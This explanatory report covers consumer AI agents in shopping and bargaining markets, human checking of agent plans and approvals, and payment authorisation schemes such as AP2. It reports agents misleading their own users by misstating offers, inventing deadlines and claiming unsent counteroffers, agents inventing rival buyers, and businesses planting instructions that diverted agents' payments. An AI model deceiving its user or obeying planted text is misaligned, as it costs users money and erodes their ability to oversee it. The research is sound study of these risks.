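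After a leak, a user can change a password or get a new card number, which makes the old one useless to whoever has it, but they can't do the same with a medical diagnosis or a child's name. A service should therefore be much more cautious about sending data that can't be replaced, even when both kinds are in the same inbox.

Other people's agents can also act on a mistake before anyone corrects it. Suppose the parent's agent tells the agents of two other families that the Lisbon trip is going ahead, and they buy non-refundable tickets. The parent's service can cancel its own bookings and send a correction, but the other agents may carry on, as most did after a correction in Vaid's experiments. The service has no authority to cancel the other families' tickets and may not know they exist. A saga needs a list of every step and a compensating action for each, but here the steps are split among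 three families and possibly three providers.

Providers could at least record which actions relied on each piece of information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the parent's service later found that an arrival date was wrong, it could then list the hotel booking, airport transfer and messages that relied on that date. Such features are rare, with only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offering any form of rollback.

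For irreversible actions, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting what the agent may do. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to a bank account.

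## Markets in which agents bargain for people

A bad bargain struck by an agent is harder for its user to notice than a deleted inbox. If an agent sells its user's old bicycle for $38 when a better agent would have got $65, the user has no reason to suspect a loss. Such losses can arise whenever two agents settle a price between themselves and the user sees only the result. Researchers have measured them in simulated markets and in one small market with real goods.

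### A simulated restaurant market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which every customer and business had its own agent. Most of the team works at Microsoft. A customer's agent might have to order empanadas from a restaurant with free parking. It could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive priced offers and pay. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team also simulated a version with contractors instead of restaurants.

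The team scored each purchase as *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*. *P* is the price paid, and *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the empanadas cost $12 on average, so *V* is $24. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with the required parking gains $14, while one who pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores.

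Even when they had to find the businesses themselves, agents running on commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more welfare than a simple rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored parking. When the researchers gave them the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they saw, even though an agent's main advantage over a person might be expected to be that it can compare a hundred without tiring.

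The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a later one is better, but the harm could grow over time because businesses would earn more by answering faster than by cutting prices. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a similar weakness in selling agents, which fixate on immediate bids instead of investigating other buyers.

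Some businesses in the simulation cheated by adding false or manipulative text to their descriptions. They used invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted instructions telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business, though its customers would still have received a meal.

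These models are now old, but some newer ones may be just as easy to deceive. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus never did. This was one writer's test of agents shopping alone, so it is better evidence that models differ than of how often real shoppers would lose money.

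### Real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent for each person then posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent made the obvious mistake of buying its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

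Anthropic secretly ran the market four times at once. In two runs, including the one whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer roughly 12% of that. A Haiku agent sold the bicycle for $38, and in another run an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65.

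People barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, but these people could compare all four runs side by side, which ordinary customers could not do.

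Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on how many items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. Its agents knew little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. An agent can therefore get a good deal on a book that its user likes less than another one on offer.

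### Broken budgets and early surrender

Both of Anthropic's markets involved friendly colleagues. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a more commercial setting, where a buyer's agent and a shop's agent negotiated over real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions to reject any price over its budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

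| Model | As buyer, agreed to pay more than its budget | As seller, agreed to sell below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, so the overspending would fall on the people least able to afford it. This failure is also the easiest to prevent, because payment software can refuse any amount above a limit.

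A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from overpaying when the limit is above the retail price. Four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though they had access to that price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it. For example, an agent with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop might accept an offer of $1,150.

Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that difference may arise simply because an agent with very little money can complete a purchase only at a low price.

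Zhu and colleagues also found that, against the same strong seller, buyer agents with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than one with a strong model. The products included property and the average payment was more than $1.4 million, so this figure is weak evidence about small purchases such as groceries.

### What has changed with newer models

The best newer models rarely accept a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In negotiations between the cheapest models, one side accepted a loss-making contract 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the most capable. These agents could easily recognise a loss because they had the formula for their own profit, whereas a shopping agent seldom knows exactly what a purchase is worth to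 its user.

How the two sides divide the gain is less predictable. When both agents used the same model, the buyer's share averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, was also the weakest seller against other companies' models. Liang and Xu conclude that paying for a more capable agent, which helped in Project Deal, doesn't reliably help when the other side uses a different company's model. They also found that the patience written into the agents' instructions strongly affected the division, so precise instructions may matter even if a general one like "negotiate hard" doesn't.

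In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied 15,000 negotiations among five leading models and found that buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gain from trade and completed the fewest deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents accurately inferred what their counterparties wanted but often failed to use this information, and that final agreements mostly followed the opening offers.

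Agents seem to negotiate better when they can consult their users. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models and had another model play the user. An agent that could consult its user earned 13.7% more on average than one that had only written instructions. A conversation at the start provided about half of that gain, and there was no gain when the user only replied with phrases like "I'll leave it to you".

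The user could see the agent's messages to them but not the negotiation. In 14.3% of the games, the agent misled or unfairly pressured its own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others invented a deadline or claimed to have sent a counteroffer they hadn't. The approval screen should therefore show the counterparty's actual offer, taken from the message record.

### An extra 8% on every purchase

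Suppose a household's agent makes 100 purchases a year and pays $54 on average where a careful buyer would pay $50. The household then loses $400 a year. This 8% overpayment is plausible, since the experiments with weaker buying agents found losses of between about 1% and 12%.

Every parcel arrives on time and contains the right item. The prices are within budget, so no spending limit blocks the purchases, and the household has no grounds for a refund because the shop charged the price the two agents agreed on. If a test measured only whether the agent bought the right item, the agent would get a perfect score for accuracy and consistency.

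Suppose a second agent always gets the $50 price but once a year orders the wrong item, and the shop refuses to take it back. The household will probably complain about this agent and may stop using it, although it costs them only an eighth as much as the first.

The household couldn't easily discover the overpayment from its own records. Its receipts don't show what it could have paid, and without comparison prices, no number of purchases would reveal the overpayment. Even if it looked up a good comparison price each time, it would need many purchases, because prices vary for many innocent reasons. If the gap between the two prices typically varies by *σ* percent from purchase to purchase, the household would need about (2.8*σ*/*d*)² purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting an average overpayment of *d* percent. With *σ* at 20 and *d* at 8, that is 49 purchases, or about six months of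 shopping.

Sellers may also cause the overpayment deliberately. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to charge customers different prices. A shop that learned which agents accept a high first offer could keep making them high offers.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study in which personalised prices cut consumers' total gains by 23% compared with the best single price, even though more than 60% of consumers paid less. A shopper could therefore be paying more than the single price while most of their friends truthfully report good deals.

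### An agent that acts only for its user

Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* proposes agents that are "loyal by design", an idea the organisation is developing with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. In its main example, an agent finds a well-rated dishwasher, orders it, complains to the manufacturer when it smells musty, and arranges the return. A loyal agent wouldn't favour shops that pay its provider a fee, such as the fee Meta plans for Muse. If such a fee caused the household's 8% loss, making the agent loyal would eliminate the loss.

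An agent can be loyal to its user and still bargain badly. The Haiku agents in Project Deal had no reason to favour the other side, yet they got worse prices. Bansal and colleagues likewise attribute the lost welfare in their market to agents' mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. The Consumer Reports proposal leaves negotiation and dealings between several agents for later work. It initially covers only agents carrying out tasks honestly for their users, and nobody has yet tested it on the kind of bargaining that caused these losses.

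A loyal agent also needs limits on how it treats others. Pan and colleagues found that involving a user roughly doubled the rate at which agents misbehaved towards the counterparty, for example by inventing rival buyers. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Lawyers are a reasonable model because they owe loyalty to a client but may not lie for them.

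### A price to compare with

Showing the user a comparison price addresses the household's problem more directly. If the approval screen showed "$54 here, $50 at two other shops, delivery included", the user could refuse. Some evidence for this comes from a randomised field study of real shoppers, cited in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026). In that study, a tool that showed the full price, including fees, eliminated most of the overcharge from fees that sellers add late in a purchase.

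The user has to see the price comparison, because some of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had the retail price and still paid more. The comparison also has to cover equivalent products and quantities. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test at McGill University in which agents with vague instructions were less likely to find the lowest unit price when inspecting product details carried a cost. If an agent that missed a cheaper pack also chooses the comparison, it may leave that pack out. A shop or provider with an interest in the sale could leave it out on purpose, so an independent source is better.

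This works for televisions and dishwashers, which many shops sell. But a used folding bicycle has no standard price, and neither does a contractor's work on a particular bathroom. For those, the best comparison is a second or third offer, which agents never get if they accept the first one.

### Audits and marketplace rules

An outside auditor can detect overpayment that one household can't, because it can examine many purchases. By the same formula, about 3,100 purchases with comparison prices would be enough to detect an average overpayment of 1%. An auditor could also copy Project Deal's method and send different agents to buy the same item. It should test each agent against several companies' selling agents, since Liang and Xu found that the result depends on which agents are paired.

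Checking that an agent followed its rules is much less useful. Xie distinguishes proving that an agent followed its instructions from proving that the values behind them were right. A seller's agent could follow a rule to take no more than half of the gain and still overcharge if it overestimated what the item was worth to the buyer. An audit also gives a provider a reason to improve future bargains, but it doesn't by itself refund anyone's $400.

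Marketplace rules could remove some of the causes. An operator could hold all offers for a minute and then deliver them together in random order, so that businesses gained no advantage by replying first. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but it is promising because the leading models in their study chose about equally often among three identical businesses in one list of search results.

Other rules have had mixed results. In the simulations in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers became more honest when customers' agents could recognise them from earlier rounds, though fraud remained common. Consumers were much worse off in one version of the market with reputations.

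A marketplace operator may also prefer not to fix the problem. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform and sellers that both exploit agents' biases, such as a preference for products in certain positions. Their combined effect almost vanished when the agent judged products only on quality and price. This is a reason to improve the agents as well as the rules, especially on open networks where nobody can enforce rules.

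### Would people do better themselves?

The main argument for accepting these losses is that most people are poor bargainers. They dislike haggling, rarely compare ten shops, and pay fees they could have avoided. If the household would have paid $58 per item on its own, an agent that pays $54 saves it $400 a year, though a perfect agent would save it twice as much.

Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier software agents, trained on eBay's records, that outperformed people by opening with more aggressive offers and bargaining for longer. Those agents were specialized, however, and the language models in Bansal and colleagues' market often accepted the first offer they received.

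Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market in which some customers had assistants that could cancel an unwanted extra before its deadline. The assistants saved their users $13.70 per day at first, and $8.70 after sellers adjusted their prices. Customers without assistants were not detectably worse off. Part of the saving came from assistants making sure a car was booked at all. The simulated customers read the fine print far more often than real people do, so the amounts are uncertain, but the study gives good reason to expect that some savings would remain after sellers respond.

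*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment in which deals between agents varied more than deals between people, because users instructed their agents differently. People who write poor instructions or can afford only a weak model may lose while the average user gains, and Project Deal suggests that they won't know they lost.

Project Deal, Magentic Marketplace and Zhu and colleagues' experiment all lacked a group of people bargaining for themselves, so none can show whether agents bargain better than the people they would replace. A fair comparison would also count the time saved. If the household's agent saves 15 minutes on each of its 100 purchases, the household pays the $400 overpayment to save 25 hours, or $16 an hour. Many people would happily pay that, but they can't make that choice unless someone tells them how much they are overpaying.

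## Experiments on when people trust and check agents

A comparison price on an approval screen protects only users who read and act on it. Researchers have tested how well people check an agent's work by giving them agents whose mistakes the researchers knew in advance.

### Working with an agent on everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people complete six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment, so participants did not risk their own money. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out one step at a time.

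The researchers divided people into four groups. One could edit the plan before the agent started, another could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

In the table, the trust figures combine the two groups that couldn't edit the plans.

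| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Good | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

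On average, 87% of people trusted the plans, whether the plans were flawed or good. Letting people edit the plans or approve actions didn't make their trust more accurate. It also didn't significantly change the overall success rate, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. For example, some people edited the alarm plan, which was already correct, and made it wrong.

He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible. Each had a clear structure and covered most of the request. The currency request involved two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. A person reading the plan would see both transactions and could spot the problem only by remembering a rule from the tutorial, which makes this flaw somewhat artificial.

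The trip to Japan is a fairer test. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved each action could compare the itinerary with the request. Most of them still missed the mismatch, but their success rate was about 23%, compared with about 5% for those who couldn't make the comparison.

GPT-3.5 is very old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. A newer agent would make fewer mistakes, but its flawed plans would probably look at least as plausible. Experience may not help users much either, since people who knew automatic assistants better were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded.

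In a small pilot for the study, nine people rated the risk of relying on the agent for ten tasks. Currency exchange, card payments and the TV repair ranked in the riskier half, and flights and the trip to Japan in the safer half. This ranking doesn't closely follow how hard a mistake is to undo, since a repair appointment is usually easier to cancel than a flight.

### Approving without reading

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

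Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder was more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. These users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more corrections however closely they watched.

Users nearly always give Claude Code permission when it asks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

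An experiment reported with the newer figure had much more worrying results. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

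Anthropic published this result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The test setting is a weaker explanation for the fall during long sessions, because the early requests came in the same setting.

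Programmers' habit of watching an agent and stepping in at the right moment probably won't carry over to most consumers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They can also run a program to see whether it works, while a family may not discover a bad hotel booking until they arrive.

The habit of clicking "approve" will probably carry over to consumers, though perhaps not to the same degree. "Pay $1,200 to this hotel?" is much easier to understand than a line of code, and people care about their own money. I expect consumers would catch more than 13.6% of bad purchases if the screen named the hotel, dates and price, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test such requests.

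Claude Code users were much more willing to challenge a whole plan, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented. Programmers know their own projects well and may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the trust that He and colleagues' participants placed in flawed plans. The rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not whether they find the errors in them.

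### When several agents agree

A user of a multi-agent service may see several agents agree. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a larger number of agents is more persuasive in itself. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Every group heard the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed.

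People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents didn't shift opinions significantly more than one did, perhaps because so much opposition made people resist.

One person in the single-agent group reported pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant said the agents' agreement had briefly made them feel "like an outsider". People didn't report being more influenced by the information itself when more agents presented it, so the agents seem to have influenced people mainly through social pressure. The sample was small, and the difference between one agent and three appeared on only one of the two topics.

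On questions of fact, people also seem to treat agreement as evidence. In the main experiment of Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 260 people made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then read advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and answered again. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one.

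The table shows what people with three advisers did when they initially disagreed with the majority.

| Prediction | Kept a correct answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one dissenter | Switched to the correct answer: advisers unanimous | Switched to the correct answer: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Wanting a second date | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

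Unanimous advisers were therefore more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. People had some reason to give weight to agreement, because the researchers had chosen models that often made different predictions. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that agreement between sources of AI advice increased reliance even though it gave no information about whether the advice was correct.

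Support from a single AI model can be enough for people to stick with a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes games in which teams of people answered questions with help from two AI models. When one model confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose three agents read a hotel's cancellation policy, and each is right 90% of the time about whether a room is refundable. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. So when all three agree, they are wrong about once in 730 times.

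Now suppose that 8% of policies contain wording that misleads all three agents. On the rest, each agent makes independent errors about 2.2% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. All three are right with probability 0.92 × 0.978³ ≈ 0.861 and wrong with probability about 0.080. When they agree, they are wrong 8.5% of the time, which is hardly better than a single agent's 10% error rate.

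| Share of each agent's errors that all three make together | How often all three agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.14% |
| Half | 86% | 5.8% |
| Four fifths | 94% | 8.5% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

Shared errors also make agents agree more often. The user sees more unanimous answers, but each is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, and sees fewer of the disagreements that would have warned them of a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that perfectly correlated votes count as a single vote, however many there are.

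Agents built on the same model are probably near the bottom of the table. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) attributes shared errors to common training, similar instructions and the agents' influence on one another. Keeping the agents apart removes only the last cause. Even separate runs of one model can settle on the same plausible wrong answer, according to *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026).

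Different models share errors too, as the Google team's test with easy questions suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between highly accurate models from different companies. Models that graded other models tended to overrate those weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

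A provider can make agreement between agents more informative by giving them different evidence. If one agent reads the hotel's policy and another gets written confirmation from the hotel, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among three agents that read the same page.

### Comparing the designs

Researchers have tested several ways to help people rely on AI appropriately, though rarely on consumer errands.

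| Design | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Better-calibrated trust was not enough by itself to improve decisions |
| Visible steps that users can edit | No improvement in calibrated trust: about 50% of judgements about plans were right either way |
| Approval of each action | Success on the Japan trip rose from about 5% to 23%, with no significant overall gain |
| Fewer confirmations | No direct test, but people caught 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 requests |
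| Check by a second AI model | Caught 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people |
| Showing a dissenting adviser | People kept a correct answer 60% of the time instead of 21% on the income task |

The finding on stated confidence comes from an earlier experiment that He and colleagues cite. A confidence score can help a user judge when to doubt an agent, but it doesn't supply the right answer. If an agent reports 60% confidence that a room is refundable, a user who doesn't know the hotel's policy still has to look it up. The score is also useless if it is no lower when the agent is wrong, a weakness the Princeton researchers found in some models.

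Showing an agent's steps can overwhelm people. One participant in the study by He and colleagues called the plans "far, far too detailed". A summary would be easier to read, but the study didn't test one, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

The automated check had by far the largest effect in Anthropic's experiment, catching 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only to 943. People would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's, so the commands it missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

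The check did less well on real cases in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. But it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats with its own automated reviewer lead to an interruption.

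This approach has already spread beyond programmers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checks would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, although its published test results cover only Claude Code. An automated check can detect many dangerous actions, but it can't determine whether a family would accept a hotel without a lift. Services should ask users to confirm only choices that depend on their preferences or would be hard to reverse, and leave routine safety checks to software.

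### Can more explanation make judgement worse?

A common objection to showing users more is that explanations may make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found this effect. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

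On the final question, the model always argued against the student's first answer, and it was right about half the time. Students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. They would have become much more accurate if they had been able to tell good arguments from bad ones.

An ordinary agent is not told to mislead its user, so the experiment probably overstates how often people would be misled in practice. But an agent that has misread a cancellation policy can explain its wrong conclusion just as fluently. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found that the features that made people trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

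The objection holds for explanations that only argue for a conclusion, but it applies less to facts that users can check themselves, such as the model number on the television receipt. In the trip to Japan, success rose when people could compare the itinerary with their request, which gives some support for this distinction. The result also shows that many people won't make the comparison unless the screen puts the two side by side.

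Feedback on results helped people more reliably. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, the participants followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, participants followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

Consumers often get no such feedback, as with the Project Deal participants who didn't notice that they had got worse deals. A provider could supply some of it by reporting later which refunds arrived, which bookings hotels honoured, and what the same goods cost elsewhere.

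## Proving what a user authorised: ChatGPT Wallet and signed mandates

Approvals also matter after a purchase, because a user who disputes a charge may have to show what they agreed to. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the AI provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All these records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The shop may have accepted the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

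### Buying shoes with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Suppose a user asks a dot for "white running shoes, under $120, by Friday". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes how the purchase works:

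1. The user adds a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card, which they need to do only once.
2. The dot finds a pair for $112, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a face or fingerprint check. This creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
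5. The shop charges the token, and the payment appears on the user's real card.

The token keeps the card number from both the dot and the shop. The fingerprint check is good evidence that the user approved the basket, but it doesn't show that it matched the original request. If the dot wrongly chose tennis shoes and the user approved them without noticing, the record will count against any claim that the dot acted without permission.

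The card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and the shop still handles delivery and returns. But card protections mostly deal with dishonest shops and stolen cards, so they are less suited to cases where a customer's own software orders the wrong thing.

A purchase can also fail after the user approves it. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases by agents, causing them to be declined or cancelled. A user who needs shoes by Friday probably won't get them in time if the shop cancels the order on Thursday.

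OpenAI doesn't intend to require approval of every purchase forever. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company's expectation that users will "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. The user would then approve a rule before the agent had found anything to buy. In a dispute, that rule would have to serve as evidence because there would be no approved basket to compare with the charge.

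### How AP2 records permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public standard for recording such rules. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, the version covered here.

AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent hasn't yet found, or closed, applying to one particular purchase.

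| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it | The shop | The wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor |
| Open version | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | Limits on the amount, payee, card, payment date and repeat purchases |
| Closed version | The shop's signed checkout, with items and prices | The payee, exact amount and card |

A hash links the two closed mandates. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Both mandates contain the hash of the checkout that the shop signed. A thief who copies the payment mandate can't use it for a different basket, because the hash of that basket won't match.

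When the user is present, the shop signs the basket and the user sees it on an approval screen (a "trusted surface" in AP2). This screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model. Once the user approves, the screen's software signs both closed mandates.

If the user will be absent when the purchase is made, they approve the limits in advance, and the approval software signs the open mandates. These contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent later finds suitable shoes, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key and sends them with the open ones. The shop and the wallet can then check that the purchase is within the limits.

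AP2 allows two kinds of signature for the user's approval. One uses a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. The other uses the AI provider's own key, if shops trust that provider. A mandate signed with the provider's key proves only that the provider's system recorded an approval, so it is weaker evidence if the user claims the provider's software made the mistake.

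### Turning a sentence into limits

The user's request for shoes has to become conditions that ordinary code can check. "Under $120" is easy to express, because the payment mandate can set a maximum of 11,999 cents. The limit still needs care, because the documentation specifies whole cents but includes an example with a maximum of 100.50.

A request for "white running shoes" is harder to handle because the open checkout mandate defines acceptable goods as a list of product numbers with titles, so the agent has to find suitable shoes and list them. If it includes a tennis shoe by mistake and the user approves the list, the mandate allows the agent to buy it. The shop compares only the product numbers, so a manipulated agent could put the title "white running shoe" beside a different product's number. The user wouldn't notice unless the approval screen looked up the product independently.

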